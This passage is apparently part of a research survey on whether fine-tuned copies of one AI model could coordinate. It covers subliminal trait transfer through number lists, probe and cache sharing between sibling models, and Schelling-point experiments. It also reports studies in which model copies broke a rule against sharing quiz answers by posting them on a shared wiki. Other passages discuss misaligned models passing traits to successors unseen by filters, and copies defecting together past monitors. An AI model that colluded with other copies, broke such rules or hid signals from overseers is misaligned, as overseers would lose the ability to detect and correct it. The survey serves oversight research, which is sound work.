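Researchers also disagree about the role of LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also saw it only with LoRA, and only with optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in a small Pythia model with full fine-tuning and a plain optimiser, so transfer requires neither LoRA nor that kind of optimiser, although both may matter in larger chat models.

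### How long does a trait last?

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten successive transfers. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on text about owls and had each write lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on each set of lists and had it write the lists for training the next fresh copy.

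The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to 20 questions asking them to choose an animal. The first students did so in 55.6 per cent of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent, while the unmodified base model never did in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's internal activity had shifted from the base model's in the direction that owl training had shifted other teachers. At one layer, the tenth generation's shift was still 57.5 per cent of its teacher's.

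Most of the loss came in the first transfer. The model with two weights behaves similarly, because a student at (½, ½) passes on exactly (½, ½) to the next, but real students continued to lose a little each time. From the first generation to the tenth, the internal measure was roughly proportional to k^(−0.11), where k is the generation, so doubling k reduced it by about 7 per cent. If that continued, the hundredth generation would still have 45 per cent of the teacher's change. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait eventually disappears.

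Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because those two wrote many usable number lists, so these lineages are not a random sample. Other teachers with the same training filled most of their answers with text, which the filter removed. In one lineage, so little data passed the filter that the trait disappeared at the first transfer.

A trait can also persist without showing in a model's answers. The students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues removed it, none of the tenth generation's 180 answers mentioned owls, but the internal measure stayed positive on every question. They then took the average change that training had made to a tenth-generation student's internal activity and added it to the untouched base. With this change, 18.9 per cent of the base's answers mentioned owls, even without the system prompt.

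Nief and colleagues found a likely reason. In their Qwen students, most of the effect came from the adapter's response to the word "Qwen" in the default prompt. Switching the adapter off at that word alone largely removed the preference. A company could therefore test a copy under one system prompt and miss a trait that appears under another.

### When the student acquires a different trait

Students do not always acquire exactly the trait their teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers favourite colours, animals and cities, and measured how each student's answers changed across 30 options of the same kind. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, they calculated

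SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log[p_after(z′)/p_before(z′)].

A teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 508 of those cases, at least one such answer came from the same group as the trait, such as similar colours or animals from one part of the animal kingdom. Early in training, students tended to move towards a whole group of related answers, and the changes later became more specific.

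Sometimes a student model picks up the topic of its teacher's trait but not the attitude. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained student copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. Asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named cats in 42 per cent of answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers if their teacher loved it and 3 per cent if their teacher hated it.

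This limits how much subliminal learning could help copies agree. If a company's coding copy strongly opposed some policy, a legal copy trained on its outputs might become preoccupied with the policy but favour it. Nobody has shown that training on numbers generated by another copy can transfer a detailed set of political or moral views intact.

### Could this pull specialised copies back together?

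Suppose the company trains its legal copy on text from its coding copy. Li and colleagues apply the same linear approximation at the student's current weights, and if the two copies are still close enough for it to hold, the legal copy's first step is roughly

ηJᵀJ(θ_code − θ_legal) = ηJᵀJ(τ_code − τ_legal).

This step cannot point away from the coding copy, so in principle it reduces the difference between the two copies. It could also weaken the legal copy's specialisation, which is part of that difference.

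The experiments only indirectly support transfer between specialised copies. In the main tests, the student is a fresh copy of a model. Vo and colleagues restarted from the base at every generation and did not test students that had already specialised or that learned from several teachers. Sibling copies have much more in common than two Pythia models with different starting weights, which suggests that some transfer would survive specialisation. But Zhang and Chen's results with small networks show that transfer can weaken when the teacher has moved far from its starting point.

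Whether the copies become more alike overall depends on which ones train on which others' outputs. Suppose, with invented figures, that only the coding copy has a trait, at a strength of 100, and that a copy trained on its outputs acquires 30 per cent of that strength. If the legal and customer-service copies both train on its outputs, the strengths become 100, 30 and 30, and both copies are closer to the coding copy. If only the legal copy does, the strengths become 100, 30 and 0, which creates a new difference between the legal and customer-service copies. A developer would have a better chance of making the copies alike by training them all on outputs from one common teacher.

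Copies can't learn subliminally from the text they exchange at work if their weights are frozen. A company has to collect one copy's outputs and train another on them, and Cursor, Harvey and Intercom have little reason to do that with each other's models. It is quite plausible within one company, since a coding copy's solutions are useful training data. Ordinary text would also express opinions openly, as the text in WildChat and Alpaca did, and these may well influence the trained copy more than any hidden signal.

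Subliminal learning matters more when a company tries to keep a trait out. A misaligned model could pass some of its misalignment to a successor through data that people had inspected and found harmless, which would help an AI such as Agent-4 in *AI 2027* shape the next generation. Filtering the text does not reliably prevent this. Liu and colleagues instead penalised the student model during training whenever its outputs moved too far towards a chosen trait. This reduced Qwen's misaligned answers from 29.5 to 6.4 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task, but the developer has to know which trait to look for.

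## Do the copies still represent things in the same way?

Subliminal learning is strongest between models with closely matching weights, which suggests that fine-tuned copies keep much of their base model's way of encoding things. Researchers have tested this more directly by comparing two models' internal activity, applying tools made for one model to the other, and moving activity from one into the other. Each test is more demanding than the one before, and two copies can pass the first but fail the rest.

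### Three tests of a shared representation

The weakest test compares the overall geometry of two models' activity. Researchers run both models on the same inputs and record the activity in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and the mean of each column subtracted. A common measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which in its simplest form is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

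where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the inputs have the same arrangement in both models, even if one arrangement is a rotated or enlarged version of the other. Suppose the coding copy encodes "breach of contract" along one axis and "late delivery" along a second, and the legal copy swaps the two. CKA would still be 1, but a tool built for the first copy would confuse the two ideas in the second. CKA also depends mostly on the directions in which activity varies most, so it can miss a change in a small but important one.

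A stricter test takes a tool trained on one model and applies it unchanged to another. The tool can be a linear probe, like those Cao and colleagues used to detect harmful requests. The probe gives activity x the score w·x + b, where w and b are learned from the first model. The tool can also be a feature dictionary, which rewrites each pattern of activity as a sum of a few learned features. If the tool still works, the two models encode the information in much the same directions. But a probe detects only differences along w, and a model may contain information that it never uses.

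In the strongest test, researchers record the output of a component in one model and insert it into the other partway through a computation. If the second model then performs the task as the first would have, it can use the first model's output. However, success on one task may not extend to others, and the inserted output can improve a model's answers while also changing how it responds.

### Do the same components keep the same job?

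*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of the third kind, on Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations, Goat on arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat on the same arithmetic with full fine-tuning. Each model was given a description of what seven boxes contained and had to say what was in one of them.

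The researchers found 72 attention heads in Llama that could do the task as well as the whole model when the output of each remaining head was replaced with its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models.

| Model | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads only | Share of performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 97% |
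| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of heads scored 1 per cent or less. The 72 heads also kept their roles, with some tracking the position of the right object and others fetching its name. Goat and FLoat used additional heads that did the same jobs. When Prakash and colleagues inserted the output of either model's fetching heads into Llama without converting it, Llama's accuracy rose to that of the fine-tuned model.

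This is good evidence that fine-tuning can strengthen a mechanism without replacing it, but it concerns one simple skill in models from 2023. The transplants also went from a fine-tuned model to its base, not from one fine-tuned copy to another.

### Do tools made for the base still work?

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied newer models and heavier training. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, to separate 200 unsafe prompts from 250 safe ones. The safe prompts contained similar alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos then tested each probe, unchanged, on two models made from the same base. One was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model, and the other was the original developer's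 chat model.

To measure rotation, Tsatsos subtracted a model's average activity on safe prompts from its average on unsafe ones and scaled the result to length 1. If u is this "safety direction", the angle between a base and its successor is

θ = arccos(u_base · u_successor).

Tsatsos first divided each coordinate of both models' activity by the base model's standard deviation in that coordinate, because a few coordinates with very large values would otherwise dominate the angle.

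Distillation rotated the safety direction by 30 to 35 degrees, and chat training rotated it by 17 to 34 degrees, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their accuracy, measured as AUC (the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one), was between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models. It changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models.

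A probe can still work after a fair amount of rotation. If safe and unsafe prompts form two equal round clouds and the only change is a rotation by an angle θ, the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them, or 87 per cent at 30 degrees. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation available to a probe trained on the new model. In all four families, this was more than expected from the probes' angles, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' output.

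Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, and most of them rotated about as much as the safety direction under distillation. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. In a preliminary run, models trained only by reinforcement learning hardly changed. Their activity had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning tends to keep a copy close to its base.

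Tsatsos compared each successor with its base, but we can use those results to estimate how far apart the siblings are. In the Llama family, the safety direction rotated by 35.1 degrees in the distilled model and 24.2 degrees in the chat model. The angle between the two siblings' safety directions must therefore be between about 11 and 59 degrees. If the two rotations were in unrelated directions, the angle would be about 42 degrees, because cos 35.1° × cos 24.2° is 0.75. Siblings may differ more from each other than either differs from the base.

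The probes also had weaknesses that AUC does not measure. On a separate set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, they flagged 29 to 42 per cent in the base models and 38 to 68 per cent in the distilled ones. Part of what survives distillation is probably sensitivity to alarming language, and anyone using the probes for monitoring would have to reset the threshold for each sibling model.

The evidence from feature dictionaries is more mixed. Tsatsos reports that Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85 per cent of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01 per cent for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. But the base dictionary for an early 2-billion-weight Gemma model reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly. In later tests on three other model families, Galichin and colleagues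 found that reconstruction was 7 to 8 per cent worse in chat models. The base features were still relevant in those models but became active in different patterns.

The failure was more serious in CLIP, the image-and-caption model. According to *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), the base's dictionary "effectively collapses" on the fine-tuned model's activity. Penalizing departures from the base's activity during fine-tuning kept CKA at 1.0. But changing many weights does not always break a dictionary. When Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights in the main layers of two language models, the original dictionaries performed only slightly worse (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*).

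Probes have transferred more reliably than dictionaries, probably because a probe needs only one direction, while a dictionary has to reconstruct a model's whole pattern of activity.

### Can a map do the same for unrelated models?

Unrelated models usually don't share a set of axes, and their activity may not have the same number of coordinates. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simple map could compensate for these differences. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion weights, which gave 110 ordered pairs of a source and a target. For each pair, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from the source's activity to the target's.

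One tool that they carried across was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activity on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it to a model's activity can make the model refuse harmless requests. They measured success as

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀),

where E₀ is the refusal rate without steering, and the other two terms are the rates with the carried direction and with the target's own. For example, if the target normally refuses nothing, its own direction raises refusals to 80 per cent and the carried one raises them to 40, then R is 50 per cent. They also carried a direction that helps to pick out correct answers, and tested it on ARC, a set of science questions, and on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

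| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal steering recovered | Gain on ARC recovered | Gain on TruthfulQA recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts like those the tool is for | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% |

For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions was enough to bring recovery to 102 per cent. Random directions recovered at most 1 per cent, so the effect was specific to the refusal direction.

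Armstrong and colleagues attribute these results to the map's coverage. A map can learn how two models correspond only along directions in which its training prompts vary. If a tool points equally along two directions and the prompts vary along only one, the map keeps only 1/√2, or 71 per cent, of the tool's length. The ordinary prompts included 600 questions from ARC but no candidate answers, and the correctness direction depends on activity after an answer. A map can therefore transfer a tool well on one subject and fail on another.

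Directions transferred about as well between model families as within them. With the relevant prompts added, refusal recovery averaged 102 per cent in both cases, and a direction from a 1-billion-weight Llama steered a 70-billion-weight Llama almost exactly as well as the larger model's own direction did. The models within a family differed in size, so they were not fine-tuned copies of one base model.

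This narrows the advantage of a common base. An overseer with access to two unrelated models can learn to translate between them, at least for these tools, by running some prompts through both. Between copies of one base, many tools work without any translation. That could matter when one copy has to use another's activity immediately, but it is much less than a private language that outsiders cannot learn.

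### How far does specialisation pull siblings apart?

Two models could start from different bases and still change in similar ways when they learn the same job. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, compared such changes in six image-and-text models fine-tuned on eight tasks. For image i and caption j, they measured how much fine-tuning changed the similarity between the model's encodings of the two:

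Dᵢⱼ = similarity after fine-tuning − similarity before.

The table of these changes has the same shape for every model architecture, so Park and Cho could compare tables directly. The tables had an average cosine similarity of 0.473 when different models were fine-tuned on the same task, and 0.227 when the same model was fine-tuned on different tasks. The task therefore predicted the changes better than the model did.

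The averages conceal large differences between pairs of tasks. Within one model, two tasks that both used satellite and aerial pictures agreed at 0.573, more than the average for one task across models. Recognising cars and recognising types of scene had a similarity of −0.149, so they changed the model in slightly opposite ways. If two changes have the same length and a cosine of 0.227, the distance between the results is

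√(2 − 2 × 0.227) ≈ 1.24

times that length. Each sibling would then be further from the other than from the base.

Park and Cho measured only what fine-tuning changed, but copies of the same base also share everything that stayed the same. The company's coding copy may therefore still have more in common with its own legal copy than with a rival's coding model. As an invented example, suppose the base's activity has length 10 and each copy adds a change of length 1 at right angles to it. If the two changes have a cosine of 0.227, the copies' total activity still has a cosine of 100.227/101, or 0.99, because each change is small compared with the base they share.

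Even on the same task, the part of the change unique to each model was about as large as the part the models shared. Still, when Park and Cho used tables from other models to teach a target model two tasks at once, the target gained 74 to 80 per cent as much as it did from its own tables. Their main experiments used image-and-text models, so the figures might differ for language models.

Narrow training can also leave a mark on activity that has nothing to do with the job. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activity,

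δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original),

and looked for words associated with it. They also added δ to the fine-tuned model's activity to exaggerate the change. A model trained on false facts about baking then wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

An AI agent with access to these results and five chances to question the models identified the general subject or purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. The best agent without them did so in 39 per cent, even with 50 chances. The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. Removing it made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, but made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text.

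A constant trace has a simple effect on probes. If a sibling's activity is x + δ instead of x, the probe's score becomes

w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ.

Every score moves by the same amount, so the probe still ranks prompts correctly but its threshold is wrong. Tsatsos's probes behaved somewhat like this on the distilled models, although other changes could have had the same effect.

Commercial specialist models may have weaker traces than these experimental ones. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Training for a realistic specialism left a partial trace, and broad chat training left little or none.

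### Can one copy continue from another's internal state?

Sibling copies do not normally share activations, but developers have a commercial reason to make them do so. As a language model reads, each attention layer computes a "key" and a "value" for every token. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier text and the values to draw information from it. Servers save both in a key–value (KV) cache so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. If the legal copy could use the coding copy's cache, it could answer questions about a long document that only the coding copy had read.

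In *DroidSpeak*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) reused one model's cache in another for eight pairs of models, each pair sharing a base and some of them siblings. Reusing the whole cache badly reduced accuracy, and most pairs lost more than half of it on questions that required facts from several documents. The damage came from a few layers. When the researchers reused the cache one layer at a time, only 11 per cent of layers, on average, were highly sensitive to the substitution.

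In practice, a model has to recompute more layers than that. To restart in the middle of the network, it needs the other model's internal state at that point, and each restart introduces a new error. In one pair, the sensitive layers were 16 to 18, 20, and 25 to 27. Recomputing all of layers 16 to 27 gave a much smaller error than recomputing only those seven. For another pair, recomputing 11 layers kept accuracy within 5 per cent of the original. Eleven layers would be about a third of the 32 in Llama 3 8B.

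*LRAgent* (Jeon, Ha and Kim, 2026) located the differences more exactly in copies fine-tuned with LoRA to plan, act and review. When the copies read the same text, the values in their caches had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 in a Llama model and 0.92 in a Mistral one. The parts computed by the frozen base weights were slightly more similar. The adapters' contributions were small and almost unrelated, with similarities of 0.05 and 0.02. Jeon and colleagues could therefore share the base part across copies and store each adapter's part separately, with little loss of accuracy.

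Sometimes a sibling does not need even that correction. In *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, Rajput (2026) gave a mathematics specialist its base model's cache for everything except the last token of the prompt. The specialist's accuracy fell from 54.4 to 49.8 per cent, while the base model alone scored 8.4 per cent under the same limit on answer length. A second specialist, trained from a different random seed, lost only 0.8 points. A specialist in answering questions about documents had no measurable loss on short texts but lost 4.5 to 6.6 points on longer ones. Adding a learned map did not improve on direct reuse.

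The clearest evidence for a sibling advantage comes from *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026), which compared methods for repairing reused caches. On a scale from 0 to 1, most methods' scores fell by less than 0.02 on average when the cache came from a sibling or the base instead of the model itself. When it came from a model with a different pretraining run, every method did worse, by up to 0.32.

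Common descent does not guarantee success, however. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, gave updated models the caches of their predecessors with no map or recomputation. The models had to find one item in a long list, and these are the results for lists of about 32,000 tokens:

| Updated model | Accuracy with its own cache | Accuracy with its predecessor's cache | Correct answers lost |
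|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 25.5% | 31.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 55.2% | 13.0% | 78.3% |

A transplanted cache can improve a model's accuracy without preserving its original answers. Because DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731's predecessor was better at this task, using the predecessor's cache corrected 24 of the updated model's wrong answers, but it also made 13 of its 49 correct answers wrong.

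A cache can also carry over how the model that produced it responds to instructions. The base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually repeated the question and scored zero. With a cache from the fine-tuned version, it scored 91 per cent on lists of about 2,000 tokens, with its own weights unchanged. The cache contained the fine-tuned model's processing of both the list and the instruction to return only the answer.

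Siblings that share caches therefore exchange more than the text a monitor can read, so Hebbar's concern about private cues in shared activations could apply to them. Shi and colleagues also warn that someone could alter a cache and that the model using it could not easily detect the change. These experiments measured accuracy and speed, not hidden messages, so they do not show whether one copy could deliberately influence another through a shared cache.

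## Can copies settle on the same choice without communicating?

Two copies that exchange neither text nor internal activity can still coordinate if each picks the option it predicts the other will pick. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described how people do this. Two strangers who have to meet in a city but can't talk beforehand might both go to the main railway station at noon, because that place and time stand out to each of them. Such a choice is called a Schelling point, and its tendency to stand out is called salience.

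If sibling models could reliably settle on the same Schelling point, they could defect together without a communication channel or a plan made in advance, both of which overseers can look for.

### Why do identical weights help?

People rely on a common culture to find a Schelling point. Identical copies have the same weights, so the same prompt makes the same options seem obvious to all of them. If a model picks option t with probability pₜ, two of its copies that choose independently agree with probability

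p₁² + p₂² + …

If another model picks the same options with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, one copy of each model will agree with probability

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

Suppose one model, asked for a month, names January 70 per cent of the time and July 30 per cent, and another model does the reverse. Two copies of the same model agree 58 per cent of the time, but copies of different models agree only 42 per cent.

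*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured these rates for 16 models and 301 people, using 12 open-ended requests such as to name a city or a colour. Some subjects simply had to answer, some earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and some earned one for giving a different answer.

| Who is paired | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
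|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% agree | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, averaged over all pairs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Identical copies were much better than people at matching each other's choices, and even different models did better than people. Much of this took no strategy, since copies already gave the same answer 58 per cent of the time when they had no reason to match. But the models also changed their answers when matching was rewarded. When asked for any positive number, they said "1" in 5.8 per cent of answers, compared with 78.8 per cent when they were trying to match.

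Trying to match did not always help. Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement with itself fell from 89 to 79 per cent when it tried to match. Deliberation may be part of the reason. When Ballestero and colleagues told models to think thoroughly but offered no reward for matching, agreement between copies fell from 57 to 45 per cent.

Copies were worse than people at making different choices from one another. That would make it harder for them to carry out any plan that requires each copy to take a different task, unless something in their prompts distinguishes them.

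### When is nothing obvious?

Copies do less well when no option stands out. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player sees either a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. Both players gain 10 points for a right guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. The first player can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player sees the animal.

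The light is useful only if both players read it the same way, and nothing in the game favours "on means cat" over "on means dog". If they read it the same way with probability q, the light earns an average of

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

This beats the 5 points they can be sure of by removing the wall only if q is above 0.75.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently treated "on" as meaning cat, so two copies of it did well together. It did badly when paired with GPT-5.2, which in one recorded game treated "on" as the natural signal for dog. Several other models had no working convention even when paired with copies of themselves, and turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw.

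The players did worse when told that their partner was an identical instance. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75 per cent of cases to about 5 per cent. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of the animal, as if its copies had a settled convention, although they had none.

Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs that played both roles in various games. Programs that the same model wrote on separate occasions often used incompatible strategies, so sharing weights did not guarantee that copies would settle on the same convention.

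*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) objects that this work used older models, such as GPT-5.2. But Hayler and colleagues also tested some newer models on the cat-and-dog game. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues' *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that more reasoning didn't reliably help models coordinate. It tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then picked the first option on the list, which doesn't help when the partner sees the options in a different order.

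The models matched or beat people on the Amsterdam questions but did worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. For example, when asked to choose among five times of the week, people converged on Saturday night while the models split between two answers. Models agreed substantially more when they came from the same family. This gives some support to the idea that common origins help, but the families consisted of successive releases and models of different sizes, so the result does not isolate the effect of a common base model.

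### How does the size of a group matter?

All these experiments pair two players, but the risks described earlier involve very large numbers of copies. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 2 to 128 players in a game inspired by real incidents in which AI agents used a public wiki and an internal store of software packages as message boards.

All the copies take the same four-question quiz at once. Each question asks what share of workers in a particular US state have construction jobs. The correct answers are random numbers, so no copy can know them from training. Each copy has private notes with two of the four answers. In every round, half of the copies have the answer and the other half need it.

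The copies' only link is a wiki that anyone taking the quiz can edit. It has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can read a page only by typing its exact title. In each round, a copy can write on one page and then read one page before it answers. A copy that needs an answer can get it only if it picks a title that another copy has used to post it. The prompt forbids sharing answers or using anyone else's, and it doesn't say that the other players are copies.

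Tan and colleagues defined the collusion rate as

collusion rate = uses / chances.

Each time a copy needs the answer in a round counts as one chance. The chance counts as a use if the copy reads the value on a page where another copy wrote it and then answers correctly. The share of games with at least one use would have been a misleading measure, because larger games have more chances. For Qwen3-8B, that share was already 99 per cent with 16 copies.

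| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 58% | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 73% | 93% |
| Average | 17% | 39% | 56% |

The rate rose with group size in every model, but it depends on whether copies post their answers and whether readers use them, as well as on whether copies can meet. Copies of Qwen3-8B that held an answer posted it in 86 to 90 per cent of rounds, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for copies of Qwen3-32B. Copies that could have met may therefore have a low rate because they mostly obeyed the rule.

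The clearest example is Claude Opus 4.6, whose copies never colluded in groups of 16 under the rule. When the researchers removed the rule, the copies settled on one page title, posted everything in their notes and reached a collusion rate of 55 per cent.

Tan and colleagues compared 14 models in groups of 16 and found no clear link between collusion and capability, as measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without the rule, collusion showed no detectable trend with capability. With the rule, more capable models colluded less, but this result depended on four Claude models that hardly ever broke the rule.

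### What happens when the group is mixed?

The titles are a cleaner measure of whether copies can settle on the same choice. In the first round, 51 per cent of the titles Qwen3-8B wrote were the state's name followed by "construction occupation share". Gemma never used that title. "Construction Employment Share" made up 76 per cent of Gemma's titles and 3.5 per cent of Qwen's.

By the formula for agreement, two Qwen copies choose the same title with probability 0.30 and two Gemma copies with probability 0.64. The two models had only two titles in common, so one copy of each matches with probability

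0.116 × 0.236 + 0.035 × 0.764 = 0.054.

If a share x of a group are Gemma copies, two copies drawn at random choose the same title with probability

f(x) = 0.30(1 − x)² + 2 × 0.054x(1 − x) + 0.64x².

For an even mix, x is ½ and

f(½) = 0.075 + 0.027 + 0.160 = 0.262.

The two models average (0.30 + 0.64)/2 = 0.47 when kept apart. In the actual games with eight copies of each, titles matched at a rate of 0.271, close to the prediction.

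The shortfall from the average always equals

x(1 − x)[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …],

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for each title. It cannot be negative, and in a mixed group it is zero only if both models choose every title equally often. Any difference in habits therefore makes a mixed group match less often than its two parts would on average.

Collusion fell less than title matching did. The collusion rate was 59.8 per cent in the evenly mixed group of 16, compared with a weighted average of 65.8 per cent for groups of 16 copies of one model. A copy needs to find only one page with the answer, and usually found that page through copies of its own model. In groups with four copies of each model, the Qwen copies colluded in 39.8 per cent of chances, close to the 36.9 per cent for four Qwen copies alone.

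A small habit such as capitalizing titles can stop two copies from choosing the same page, because the wiki treats "construction share" and "Construction Share" as different pages. Models from the same family don't necessarily choose the same title either. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B matched titles with probability 0.027, less often than Qwen3-8B matched Gemma. Qwen3-32B matched Gemma with probability 0.45, though that figure is based on fewer titles because Qwen3-32B seldom wrote any.

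### Can numbers make up for divergence?

A larger group can compensate for a poor match between individuals. Say that a copy with the answer "covers" a copy that needs it if the first has posted the answer on the page that the second reads. If each of h copies does this independently with probability π, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − π)ʰ.

When π is only 5 per cent, the chance is 34 per cent for 8 copies and 96 per cent for 64. So even if fine-tuning made copies much less likely to choose the same title, a large enough group might still share answers.

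Adding copies helps only if the mismatch is random. Suppose one copy in ten reads a page that half of the others write on, and the other nine read pages that nobody writes on. The average chance that a copy reads a page another copy writes on is still 5 per cent, but no more than 10 per cent of copies will find an answer, however many are added. Similarly, adding coding copies wouldn't help legal copies that always looked under a title the coding copies never used.

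Tan and colleagues account for this in their own prediction by estimating π separately for each copy that needed an answer in a group of two. They also allow for made-up answers that some copies post. For groups of 4, 8 and 16 copies, the predicted collusion rates were typically within one or two percentage points of the measured ones. For Gemma, the predicted rate reached 79 per cent with 64 copies and stayed there with 128, as one would expect if some copies looked under titles that no other copy used.

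Having more copies helps in this game because one match is enough, but it hurts when every copy has to make the same choice at the same moment. If each copy independently picks the most obvious option 90 per cent of the time, two copies both pick it 81 per cent of the time, but 64 copies all pick it only about 0.1 per cent of the time. Tan and colleagues cite experiments by Yuan and colleagues (2026) in which larger groups coordinated worse when every agent had to select the same target in the same step. A takeover attempt that a single early or late copy could expose would be more like those experiments than like the quiz.

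### How do earlier choices guide later ones?

With 32 or more copies, four of the five models colluded more than predicted. Gemma reached 93 per cent with 128 copies, compared with a predicted 79 per cent. In a large group, a copy reads pages on which many others have already written, and those notes can change what it does next, an effect Tan and colleagues call precedent.

Seeing more notes made Gemma copies more likely to post their own answers. In games with 64 copies, those that first had an answer to share in the second round posted it 38 per cent of the time if the page they had read in the first round carried 16 to 31 notes, and 68 per cent of the time if it carried 32 to 63.

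To check whether the page was the cause, the researchers copied pages from 64-copy games into two-player games. Posting rose from 20 to 63 per cent, close to the 67 per cent in the 64-copy games.

The Gemma copies seem to have taken the notes as evidence that posting answers was normal, rather than as a favour to return. Notes that answered the question a copy had just needed help with raised posting from 19 to 42 per cent, but the same sentences about a different state raised it to 65 per cent. Bare numbers did not raise it.

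Precedent worked differently in Qwen3-8B. In two-player games, 72 copies held an answer in the first round and read a page with only their own notes. Of these, 23 later stopped using the wiki and guessed. None of the 28 copies whose page had another copy's note did this. In larger groups, few pages have only one copy's notes, so this behavior almost disappeared.

Models with different origins also influenced one another in this way. When Gemma, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120B each rewrote the same notes, Gemma's versions tended to have the strongest effect whichever model read them. After adjusting for such differences between writers, the three models responded slightly less to their own notes than to one another's. Matching habits therefore help copies find the same page, but once they have found it, precedent might influence them just as much even if fine-tuning has made them different.

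### Does it help to know that the others are copies?

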